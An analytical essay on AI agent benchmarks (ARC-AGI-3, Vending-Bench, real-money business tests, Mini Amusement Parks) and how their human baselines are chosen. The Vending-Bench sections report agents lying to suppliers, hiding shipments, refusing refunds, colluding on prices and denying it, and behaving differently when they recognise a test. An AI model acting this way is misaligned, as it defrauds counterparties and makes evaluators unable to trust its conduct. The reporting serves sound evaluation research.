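### Why the score reached its maximum

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally uses actions about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient, thinking that even an agent able to finish a game might need far more exploration than a person.

The change of harness explains only part of the rise. Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, although news reports often compare them, as TNW admits it did. With the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and the adapter added another 37. This split is inexact because a harness's effect depends on the model. OpenAI's two settings had added 25 points for Sol, though on the easier public games. The score with the standard harness has since reached 81.2%, so models would probably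 have approached the maximum without the adapter, but later.

Determinism helps in two ways. The cruder way is replay, and the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by repeating recorded human moves. Replay can't explain high scores on games whose solutions the agent has never seen, but determinism helps there too, because a single observation can settle what a move does in a given situation, and a plan based on the right rules will work when the agent carries it out.

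Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema around this idea. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games in July, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the official harness. Opus played every game first, Fable replayed those on which Opus scored below 80, and the better result counted. Astra did something similar in its notes on the official runs, recording objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own.

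However, the games were just as deterministic in March, when no model reached 1%, so determinism doesn't explain how models became able to work out the rules. It does make a perfect score attainable for an agent that can work them out. If moves sometimes failed at random, even an excellent player would have unlucky levels, and the cap would prevent its lucky levels from fully making up for them.

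The cap best explains why the score no longer separates the strongest agents. An agent scores 100% whether it uses half or a quarter as many actions as the human baseline on every level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Removing the caps would separate those two agents, but a few exploits could then dominate the average, which the caps are meant to prevent. Reporting the typical share of actions saved, as ARC Prize does with its 51.7%, would avoid most of that problem. This measure would have no score that marks the task as complete, since nobody knows the fewest actions possible the first time an agent plays a game. The prompt would also have to change, because it currently gives winning as the goal and doesn't mention using few moves.

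## Vending-Bench: profit as the objective

Vending-Bench has no score cap like the one that lets strong agents tie on ARC-AGI-3. Andon Labs designed the simulated shop so that an extremely capable agent could in theory make almost unlimited money. Good agents' balances still differ by thousands of dollars, so the score can rank them. Comparing them with people is harder because the benchmark's human data is weak.

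### How the shop works

In the original version, described by Backlund and Petersson, the starting money and daily fee are the same as in version 2, and the machine has twelve slots, six of them for large items. If the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes a reply the next day using information about that company from the web. To order, the agent has to give the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number for payment.

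The agent can operate the machine only by sending instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a worker on site and can stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Each tool use moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. Every morning, the agent learns what customers bought.

An equation plays the part of the customers. For each product, GPT-4o chooses typical daily sales $b$, a reference price $p_0$ and a price elasticity $\varepsilon$, which measures how strongly sales react to price. Written as a formula, the steps that Backlund and Petersson describe come to roughly

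$$q = b\left(1+\varepsilon\,\frac{p-p_0}{p_0}\right)m+\text{noise},$$

where $q$ is the number sold that day, $p$ is the agent's price, and $m$ combines multipliers for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. A good variety raises sales, while too many options can cut them by up to half. The program rounds the result and never sells more than the machine holds.

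Suppose a drink sells 8 cans a day at its reference price of $2.50, its elasticity is −1.5, and $m$ is 1. Raising the price by 20%, to $3, cuts sales by 30%, to 5.6 cans. If the agent pays $1 per can, its daily profit falls from $12.00 to $11.20. The wholesale price affects profit more. At a selling price of $2.50, the drink earns $8.80 a day if the agent pays $1.40 per can and $16.00 if it pays $0.50. The agent isn't shown the drink's base sales, reference price or elasticity, so it has to infer them from noisy sales data.

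Version 2, released in November 2025, kept this sales simulation but made buying harder. Andon Labs says it drew on its experience with real vending machines. Even honest suppliers now try to get the most out of their customers, according to the company, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Agents also received better tools for notes and reminders.

The original Vending-Bench stopped each run after 2,000 messages instead of after a full year, so an agent that used many messages per day had fewer days in which to sell. A slide from an Andon Labs talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) lists about 2,000 turns for a run and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown.

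### One newcomer and one calculation

The two versions have very different human figures.

| | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the human figure | One newcomer's run | A calculation by Andon Labs |
| Period | 67 simulated days | One simulated year |
| What counts | Cash and unsold stock | Bank balance |
| Human figure | $844 | About $63,000 |
| Best agent's average | $2,218 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $16,484 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
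| Agent's share of human figure | 263% | 26% |

Agents became far better at running the shop between the two versions, yet their standing against the human figure fell from well above it to about a quarter of it. Almost all of that reversal comes from replacing a newcomer with a hypothetical expert. The newcomer gained about $5 a day, while the estimate assumes $206 a day, roughly forty times as much. (The newcomer's gain includes unsold stock and covers only the first weeks, when a player is still learning.)

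The average for o3-mini was only $63 above the newcomer's result, a lead that a second human attempt might have erased. The newcomer kept selling until the end of the run, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 82% of the way through on average, and its worst run ended at $476. But a bad run was more likely to show up in Sonnet's results because it had five runs to the newcomer's one. Backlund and Petersson expect people's results to vary less than the models' did, which they could have checked by testing a few more people.

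Andon Labs based the $63,000 estimate on the most profitable product that agents had found in the first runs of version 2, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could get suppliers to halve their prices and could use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock and price the machine. This gave $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,200, plus the starting $500.

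A player at the start of the year doesn't know which product will turn out best. Andon Labs picked it with hindsight, after several agents had each spent a year searching. The player also can't know how far suppliers will lower their prices. Andon Labs supports its half-price assumption by noting that people often persuade the AI agents running its real vending machines to give them goods for free. This shows that a language model can be a poor negotiator when selling to customers, but a simulated wholesaler may behave differently.

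Sixty days may also be too short to find the best set-up. The player would have to separate the effects of price, variety and weather while seeing only two of the twelve monthly multipliers. The three steps also leave out late deliveries, refunds and suppliers that close, all of which would lower the total.

The estimate could also be too low. Andon Labs calls its assumptions conservative because an agent can sell goods worth far more than snacks, and the company's real machines have sold tungsten cubes for $500. The $63,000 is therefore a rough target that could be too high or too low, although Epoch AI treats it as "skilled-human performance".

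### What separates high and low balances

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in mid-November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark. The table below lists that score with other selected results that Andon Labs has published, with margins where available.

| Agent | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
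| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

Carbon leads Astra by $970, less than the margin on Astra's score, so more runs could easily reverse their order. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is much safer, at more than $4,300. In September, Andon Labs fitted a straight line to successive record scores and found a rise of about $822 a month. At that rate, agents would take almost five years to reach $63,000, but progress may not stay linear.

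The balance excludes the cost of running the agent. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year costs $810 to run with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

*AutoVend* notes that a final balance alone does little to explain why an agent did well or badly. In the original version, logs often showed the agent breaking down. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived. It failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's memory filled up.

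The best agents now get through the year without this kind of collapse. Andon Labs reports that high scorers keep using their tools at a steady rate and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Weaker agents were too trusting: GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40, nearly the retail price in the example above.

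### Profit by deception

An agent can also get lower prices by lying. The main objection to an objective like profit is that it rewards any conduct that raises the number, including conduct the designers would not want. Andon Labs wrote "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance" in the version 2 prompt to make clear exactly what agents should maximise.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in text the model could see when it made the statement, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it was paying $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested from its own supplier without success. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and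 presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

The other two new models behaved no better. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods they had never charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

The simulation makes some of this conduct more profitable than it would be in a real shop. The published sales equation has no term for reputation, so under that equation an agent that refuses a refund saves the money without reducing the next day's sales. A real shopkeeper might lose the customer or end up in court.

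Agents misbehave in other ways in Vending-Bench Arena, where several of them run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another but are scored separately. In four games between the three new models, each earned less on average than it had alone (GPT-6 Sol fell from $14,428 to $10,530), so agents have a reason to agree on prices. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that in an earlier contest GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Futurism describes a Claude model that organised a price cartel and sent rivals to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later.

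*Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests of Claude models, describes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down less profitable agents. An agent that cheats under that threat may not cheat when simply told to make money. But Opus 5.5 told the lies described above in runs without competitors.

Agents don't need to cheat to score well. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it had the highest balance at the time. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and still made less than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. A single lie can lower a price, as the soda example shows, but differences in skill between models are large enough to hide the effect on the final balance. Leaderboard position therefore doesn't show whether an agent was honest, and a buyer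 who wants an honest agent also needs the logs.

Binary tasks can also reward cheating, as when agents looked up benchmark answers online, but the incentive ends once the agent meets the success condition. An agent maximising a balance can keep gaining from lies until the last day. Designers can reduce this incentive by charging the agent for withheld refunds or disqualifying runs that contain fraud, provided they can detect it reliably.

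Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that the lies arise because models learn bad behaviour when training rewards it, and then justify it to themselves. Logs can show the justifications, but not whether training caused the behaviour. To test that, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different rewards.

### An agent that recognised the test

In November 2026, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized it was being tested. 新智元 quotes the model as recalling from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. Fable treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customer complaints as test questions. It was partly right, because the benchmark's public description lists failing suppliers and refund demands.

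Fable also traded cautiously. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. In the drink example, paying $1.40 instead of $1.00 per can cuts the shop's profit by more than a quarter. Fable finished twelfth. Andon Labs says its risk aversion explains only part of the result and that it also had trouble remembering what it had done.

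Fable 5.2 still earned 78% more than Fable 5.1, so recognising the test didn't prevent a large improvement. Recognising it may even have helped, since a player who knows the form of the sales equation can look for the right numbers instead of guessing what drives demand. To measure the net effect, an evaluator would have to run the same model with and without clues that the shop is simulated.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran an experiment of this kind on a different task, one with a deliberately planted shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows that a belief about being tested can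 change what this model does.

Anthropic's own figures don't show how large the effect is elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a closely related model. In 43% of the test transcripts, a judge found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, or in which direction.

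An agent's beliefs about the simulation make Vending-Bench's evidence about conduct harder to interpret than its evidence about skill. An agent that believes its suppliers are programs may lie to them more freely than it would to people, while one that believes its honesty is being graded may lie less. Either a clean or a bad record in the simulation could therefore mislead a shop owner. The balance could also mislead if the agent holds back because it expects traps that are rare in real business.

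### Agents with real money

Experiments with real businesses have no simulated customers, although an agent may still suspect a test. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) reported giving seven agents $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 had invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, though Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Since agents have deceived real people in pursuit of profit, the misconduct in Vending-Bench can't be dismissed as a product of its simulated suppliers.

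Andon Labs' test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), restricts how agents may earn money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, a bank account, payment services, web hosting and email. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours.

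All fifteen lost money. The table combines Faisal's revenue figures with the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130, $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs as saying that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. The calculation was correct for this contest, in that an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen businesses.

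The short horizon partly explains this. Advertising and a new website cost money immediately, but repeat customers and a reputation take longer than 77 hours to build, so even a good business might show a loss by then. Likewise, the best plan for the drinks stall was never to buy a machine if the stall closed early. Also, with only five businesses per model, chance alone could explain Astra's $113 advantage over Fable.

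Fable traded timidly in the simulated shop, but here it advertised heavily and made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. Suspicion may have held it back in Vending-Bench, though the contrast is only weak evidence of this because the two tasks differ in so many ways.

MMM-Bench has no human participants. The closest it comes to a human comparison is for advertisements, which brought in all 12 sales. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The 4% figure is for established businesses in general, and people who had to invent a company and make it profitable in 77 hours might also have lost money.

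## Mini Amusement Parks: agents against expert players

Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs) has people and agents run the same simulated theme park, whereas the real businesses in MMM-Bench had no human competitors. People finish far ahead of agents in MAPs, but the size of their lead is harder to determine because they had unlimited practice and the two versions of the paper give different figures.

### How the park works

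The park is a 20-by-20 grid with an entrance, an exit, paths and some water. Each morning the manager takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a janitor or changing a price. Guests then spend the day in the park. Easy mode lasts 50 days and medium mode 100, and the score is the park's value on the last day.

Rides attract guests and come in three kinds (carousels, Ferris wheels and roller coasters) and four grades named after colours. A yellow carousel costs $250 and holds six people, with tickets capped at $4. A red roller coaster costs $100,000 and holds 22, with tickets capped at $50. The manager can sell any ride for 66% of its price, so a late purchase wastes less money than in the drinks stall, where a machine had no resale value. For a red coaster, the manager has to recover the remaining $34,000 by the last day. Each full run takes in $1,100 and costs $100, so 34 full runs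 are enough if the coaster never breaks down.

More capacity and a better park rating bring more visitors. The rating falls when the park is dirty or rides are out of service, so the manager also needs janitors and mechanics. Guests get hungry and thirsty, and shops throw away unsold stock at the end of each day. Position also matters, because water makes rides close to it more exciting, guests prefer nearby attractions, and souvenir shops and cash machines serve only people who walk past.

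Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues model each guest with 14 hidden variables. A hungry guest looks for food, but the simulator picks the food shop at random from a distribution, so the same park earns different amounts on different days.

In easy mode, every grade is available from the start. In medium mode, the manager starts with only yellow items and must unlock the others through research, which costs between $2,000 and $32,000 a day. It therefore has to decide what to research well before it can afford to build the unlocked items.

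### Practice and prior knowledge

The benchmark has four settings that differ in what a player may know beforehand. One gives only the manual, which lists every price and rule of thumb. Another gives only 100 days of practice, a third gives both, and the last has no restrictions.

The agent practices in a sandbox with five park layouts, all different from the three used for scoring. In the sandbox, it can give itself $99,999,999, unlock all research, undo a day or start again, and the first 250 of these special actions don't count towards its 100 days. Unlike an agent in Vending-Bench, it can therefore replay a day to see how much of a result was luck.

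After each practice step, the agent writes a short note for later use. The harness adds all of these notes to the prompt for the scored game.

### Five models from 2025

In the main experiment, five models played each of the three layouts three times with only the manual. The harness prompted the model to reason in writing before each action and gave it the current park plus the last five states and actions. In the July 2026 revision of the paper, GPT-5 has the highest manual-only scores, at 8.80% of the human ceiling on easy and 4.44% on medium.

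The underlying dollar values are easier to compare than such percentages because they don't depend on the human players. The table gives each agent's average park value over the three layouts, calculated from the results in the first version (November 2025).

| Model | Easy, manual only | Easy, after practice | Medium, manual only | Medium, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $120,600 | $135,000 | $93,000 | $148,000 |
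| Grok 4 | $54,100 | $20,500 | $11,500 | $16,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $34,900 | $6,000 | $22,100 | $15,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $28,500 | $9,500 | $12,300 | $8,100 |
| GPT-5 Nano | $2,400 | $1,200 | $7,500 | $1,300 |

The human records in that version averaged about $835,000 on easy and $2.06 million on medium, which lasts twice as long. But four of the five models, playing with only the manual, ended medium with a less valuable park than they had built on easy.

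Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues take this as evidence of weak long-horizon planning. That is a reasonable reading, but medium mode both doubles the number of days and locks most of the attractions. A 100-day game with everything unlocked would show whether the length itself is the problem.

The harness may also have lowered the models' scores. An agent that sees only the last five days can't look up what happened to attendance three weeks ago, whereas a person playing in a browser can roughly remember. On ARC-AGI-3, letting a model keep its earlier reasoning made a very large difference. Nobody has published the same test for MAPs, so it isn't clear how much a better harness would narrow the gap between models and people.

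### Why practice rarely helped

Practice raised the average park value for GPT-5 in both modes and for Grok 4 on medium. It lowered the average in the table's other seven comparisons, sometimes drastically, with Sonnet's average on easy falling by more than four fifths.

The agents' notes partly explain this. Many repeated the manual, and others contained wrong conclusions based on a single day. After Grok 4 sold a duplicate roller coaster, the park went from a daily loss of $18,880 to a profit of $6,966, and Grok 4 noted that removing a duplicate ride can increase profit. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say the change probably came from paying for a ride one day and receiving the sale price the next. Sonnet credited a food shop with raising the park rating from 11 to 46. The researchers think this increase was far too large for one shop to cause and was more likely due to cleanliness.

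In six of its nine runs with the notes, Sonnet also repeatedly failed to write its actions in the required format, and eventually chose to wait until the game was over. Its performance therefore fell after practice partly because it couldn't handle a long prompt, a problem that better notes might not have fixed.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 without the manual. On easy, its average park value fell from about $121,000 to $39,000, and practice brought it back up to $82,000. Practice should help most when a player hasn't read the rules, but on medium, practice without the manual reduced the value from $71,000 to $17,000. GPT-5 tended to build a Ferris wheel too early there and kept demolishing attractions that underperformed. The researchers found one note that recommended a cheap Ferris wheel, but they couldn't establish that it was the cause.

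### A placement rule and a look ahead

Two further experiments gave part of the model's job to a program. In the first, the model still chose what to build, but a simple rule determined where. The program selected from the four empty tiles closest to the entrance and existing buildings, favouring tiles near water for rides and tiles beside several path tiles for shops that depend on passers-by.

On easy difficulty, the rule raised GPT-5's score from 8.80% to about 14.9% and Sonnet's from 2.28% to about 5.0%, based on the revision's human records. Agents that received images of the park scored lower than the plain versions, at about 5.7% for GPT-5 and 1.28% for Sonnet.

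Most of GPT-5's gain came from one layout, "ribs", where its average park value rose from $169,000 to $445,000. On another, "zig_zag", the average fell from $39,000 to $27,000, probably because the path winds back and forth, so neighbouring tiles on the grid can be a long walk apart, and the rule measures closeness without following the path. GPT-5 also makes this mistake on its own in that layout.

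As a side effect, the rule also broke up clusters of identical rides, which models tend to build and guests dislike. The models' poor spatial reasoning therefore can't explain all of the gain.

The second experiment tested planning under randomness, using GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the five models. Before each action, the harness had the model play out five four-day continuations in a simulator, then took the first action of the best one. One version used the real simulator, and the other used WALL-E, a learned simulator in which a language model predicts the next day, aided by rules derived from earlier games.

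In the first version of the paper, the real simulator raised Nano's score from 0.36% to 1.53% on easy and from 0.64% to 2.03% on medium. The gain on easy is closer to threefold in the revision because its human records are higher. The learned simulator lowered the easy score to 0.07%. Looking ahead with the real simulator made an easy game take about eight times as long and raised its cost from $0.13 to $3.78. The learned simulator was even slower and more expensive.

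A four-day look-ahead misses research benefits that arrive a month later, so the gain probably comes from avoiding immediate blunders. The gain still shows that Nano could propose better actions than the ones it usually took, and that a reliable forecast was enough to identify them. The failure of the learned simulator is the more practical result, because no real business has a perfect one.

A reliable forecast may not help if the model has to decide when to consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that models often did worse when required to use a simulator than when it was optional. GPT-5 sometimes didn't use it at all during an episode, even when told to use it before every action. In MAPs, the harness made the comparison, so the model couldn't skip it.

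### What went wrong in the logs

On medium, Claude and Gemini spent more than 40% of their turns waiting, while the best human players almost never waited. A manager sometimes has to save for a purchase but can still adjust stock or hire an affordable janitor in the meantime, which the models usually didn't do. GPT-5 waited in only 2.65% of its turns, which may be part of why it did best.

The models often wasted their research. Models other than GPT-5 researched the blue roller coaster in 14 runs and never built it in 13 of them. It costs $18,000, far more than the other blue rides, and these parks were too small to pay for it. GPT-5 built what it unlocked, although in one run it took 16 more days to afford its first blue coaster. Expert players also research shops and staff, which the models rarely did.

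Some failures look like the overreaction to noise discussed for the drinks stall. Grok 4 put a souvenir shop in an excellent spot near the entrance. After one day with two customers, $30 in sales and $172 in costs, it sold the shop for a third less than it had paid, when ordering less stock would have solved the problem. Grok also spent heavily on surveys, which cost $500 per guest. Sonnet sometimes sold a ride and rebuilt it elsewhere, even though moving it would have been free.

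GPT-5 had the opposite problem. It expanded faster than its cheap janitors could clean, in some runs building as many as ten copies of the same ride. Attendance then rose and fell in a cycle. A busy day left the park dirty, which kept guests away the next day, and the crowds returned once the janitors caught up. Better staff would have ended the cycle, but GPT-5 usually spent the money on more roller coasters.

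### Where the human ceiling comes from

The human scores come from a public online leaderboard, where players can attempt a layout as many times as they like and share strategies. This puts them in the unrestricted setting, while the agents in the main experiment had only the manual and had never seen the layouts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the human scores as an upper bound that shouldn't be used as a direct comparison. But the abstract of the first version reports the factor by which humans outperform the models without mentioning the difference in conditions.

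Skyfall, the company behind the benchmark, describes the people tested as "internal and external testers" in its launch post, *Can current AI systems actually run a business?* Some of them therefore worked for Skyfall and may have known the game's mechanics better than anyone could learn them from a manual.

The comparison also uses the best human result but the agent's average. On the "the_islands" layout, Grok 4's easy parks averaged $122,900, which was 16% of the human record at the time. The spread of its three runs implies that one reached about $340,000, or 45% of that record.

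Practice may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5 placed rides on islands its guests couldn't reach, a mistake a careful beginner might well avoid. But the published scores can't show how much of the gap is due to skill. To measure that, Skyfall would need to give new players the manual, let each play an unfamiliar layout once, and report their average score. The benchmark already has a setting for this kind of test.

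Skyfall also has a commercial interest in the result. Gizmodo's *This startup wants to buy a company* reports that Skyfall's founders want to move beyond the limitations they see in large language models, and two of the founders co-wrote the paper. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the agents' scores. The choice of human comparison, which makes language models look weak, is harder to check from outside.

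### Why the gap grew between versions

In the first version of the paper, people outperform agents by 6.5 times on easy and 9.8 times on medium. In the July 2026 abstract, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give 11.4 and 15.3 times, and now call the players "expert humans". The gap seems to have widened because the human records rose while the agents' results stayed the same.

The first version lists the human record for each layout:

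| Layout | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| the_islands | $760,954 | $4,262,963 |
| ribs | $1,263,302 | $1,037,310 |
| zig_zag | $481,700 | $887,772 |

On the islands, the medium record was more than five times the easy one, while on ribs the best player made less in 100 days than in 50. Research makes the medium game harder, but gaps this irregular suggest that players hadn't yet found the best strategies everywhere.

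The score is the average of the agent's percentages on the three layouts. Suppose that the agents' park values stayed the same and the easy record on the islands rose to about $2.45 million, the one on ribs to about $1.4 million, and the one on zig_zag not at all. GPT-5's percentages would then be

$$\frac{154{,}456}{2{,}450{,}000}\approx 6.3\%,\qquad \frac{168{,}727}{1{,}400{,}000}\approx 12.1\%,\qquad \frac{38{,}655}{481{,}700}\approx 8.0\%,$$

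which average 8.8%, the revised score. The same three records also reproduce Sonnet's 2.28% and both models' scores with the placement rule. This is an inference from the percentages, but four results from three unknown records would be unlikely to match by accident.

If the agents' values stayed the same, the record on the ribs layout must have risen on medium, because even infinitely high records on the other two layouts could not have lowered GPT-5's score from 7.16% to 4.44%. If ribs was the only record to rise, it nearly doubled, to about $2 million.

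The headline ratios also mix two settings. The table below shows GPT-5's score in each version, with the human lead in brackets.

| GPT-5's setting | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, manual only | 13.89% (7.2×) | 8.80% (11.4×) |
| Easy, after practice | 15.47% (6.5×) | about 8.7%, inferred (11.5×) |
| Medium, manual only | 7.16% (14.0×) | 4.44% (22.5×) |
| Medium, after practice | 10.21% (9.8×) | 6.52% (15.3×) |

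Both abstracts appear to use the best agent score in each mode, regardless of setting. In the first version, both of those scores came after practice. In the revision, the 11.4 figure uses the manual-only score, while the 15.3 figure uses the score after practice. Comparing these two figures understates the effect of a longer horizon, because the experts' lead with the manual only grows from 11.4 to 22.5 times.

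The higher records also seem to have reversed one of the findings. In the first version, practice raised GPT-5's score on easy from 13.89% to 15.47%. Most of the improvement was on the islands, where its average park rose from $154,000 to $210,000, and on zig_zag it did worse. Once the islands record had tripled, the same improvement added a third as many percentage points, and practice appears to have lowered the overall score slightly. GPT-5's parks were the same under both sets of records, so a conclusion about whether an agent learns can depend on how well people have played a particular map.

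### How old the results are

All five models date from 2025, and the July 2026 revision kept them. No scores for newer models seem to have been published. Later models have since overtaken these five on other tests, so the percentages don't measure the current gap between people and AI.

Results from other business simulations suggest that the gap between agents and expert players has changed. In the simulated software company of Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5's best run turned the initial $1 million into $47.1 million, although most models lost money, according to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026). That simulation has no map to lay out and no walking guests, so success in it doesn't guarantee a good park. Still, the result makes Skyfall's claim that language models "cannot run systems" hard to defend using scores that GPT-5 and its contemporaries earned in 2025.

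## Which people, which conditions and which formula

Human players in Mini Amusement Parks could practise as long as they liked, while those in ARC-AGI-3 had one attempt at games they had never seen. Each benchmark sets 100% at its human players' performance, so a score of 50% means that an agent did half as well as a record holder in Mini Amusement Parks, but that it used somewhat more moves than first-time players in ARC-AGI-3.

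### Five kinds of baseline

| Baseline | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average newcomer | Does the agent beat a typical person who is new to the task? | The average participant in ARC-AGI-2 |
| Median first-time player | Does it match ordinary play by people who got through the task? | ARC-AGI-3 since April 2026 |
| Selected expert | Does it match someone already known to be good? | WebShop's best seven of thirteen workers |
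| Best result after unlimited practice | How far is it from the best play anyone has found? | Mini Amusement Parks |
| Designers' estimate | How far is it from what the designers think is possible? | The $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2 |

An employer deciding whether to use an agent probably cares about the selected expert, and someone asking whether AI has reached general human ability cares more about the newcomers. A record is useful for seeing how much room for improvement is left, but it depends on how many people tried. If players' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 players will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above. Growing a leaderboard from 10 players to 100 therefore raises the record by about one standard deviation, even if no player improves. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI system to match the best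 person in a sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

One remedy is to report human results at several positions in the ranking. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each game through the same interface as the agents, without AI tools or code, and paid extra for the highest scores. It reports results for the best player, the best three and the best five, so readers can see whether the human result depends on one exceptional student.

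Some baselines come from people who never did the benchmark's task. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, takes most of its human means and standard deviations from published studies. According to its documentation, the resulting scores do not compare agents with people on the same platform. In its picture-recognition task, the images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would probably beat the baseline, which would make the agents' scores too high.

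### ARC-AGI-2's two human scores

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) listed human scores of 100% for a panel of "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average.

No individual participant achieved the human panel's 100% score in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 407 people worked on candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions, and the average participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 new grids, which the paper calls test pairs. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts, so the panel would have scored 100% however many candidate puzzles nobody could solve. The score shows that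 people can solve the puzzles that were kept.

The rule also lets in some puzzles by luck. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle. If nine people try it, the chance that two or more succeed is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^9-9\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^8\approx 26\%,$$

so about a quarter of such puzzles would pass as solvable by ordinary people.

The average human score is also unclear. Participants solved 62% of the test pairs they attempted, including pairs from puzzles that the researchers later discarded. Chollet and colleagues also give 66% and 75%, depending on how they aggregate the attempts. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, covers only the 120 withheld puzzles used for the official AI scores. Nine or ten people usually tried each of these puzzles and about 4.8 solved it on average, so the average person's score was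 53% or lower. According to the post, the 75% may be so much higher because it includes a large set of easier training puzzles.

The post also reports that Gemini Deep Think reached 85%, which is 15 points below the human panel and at least 25 points above the average participant. Whether AI trails or outperforms people therefore depends on which human baseline is used.

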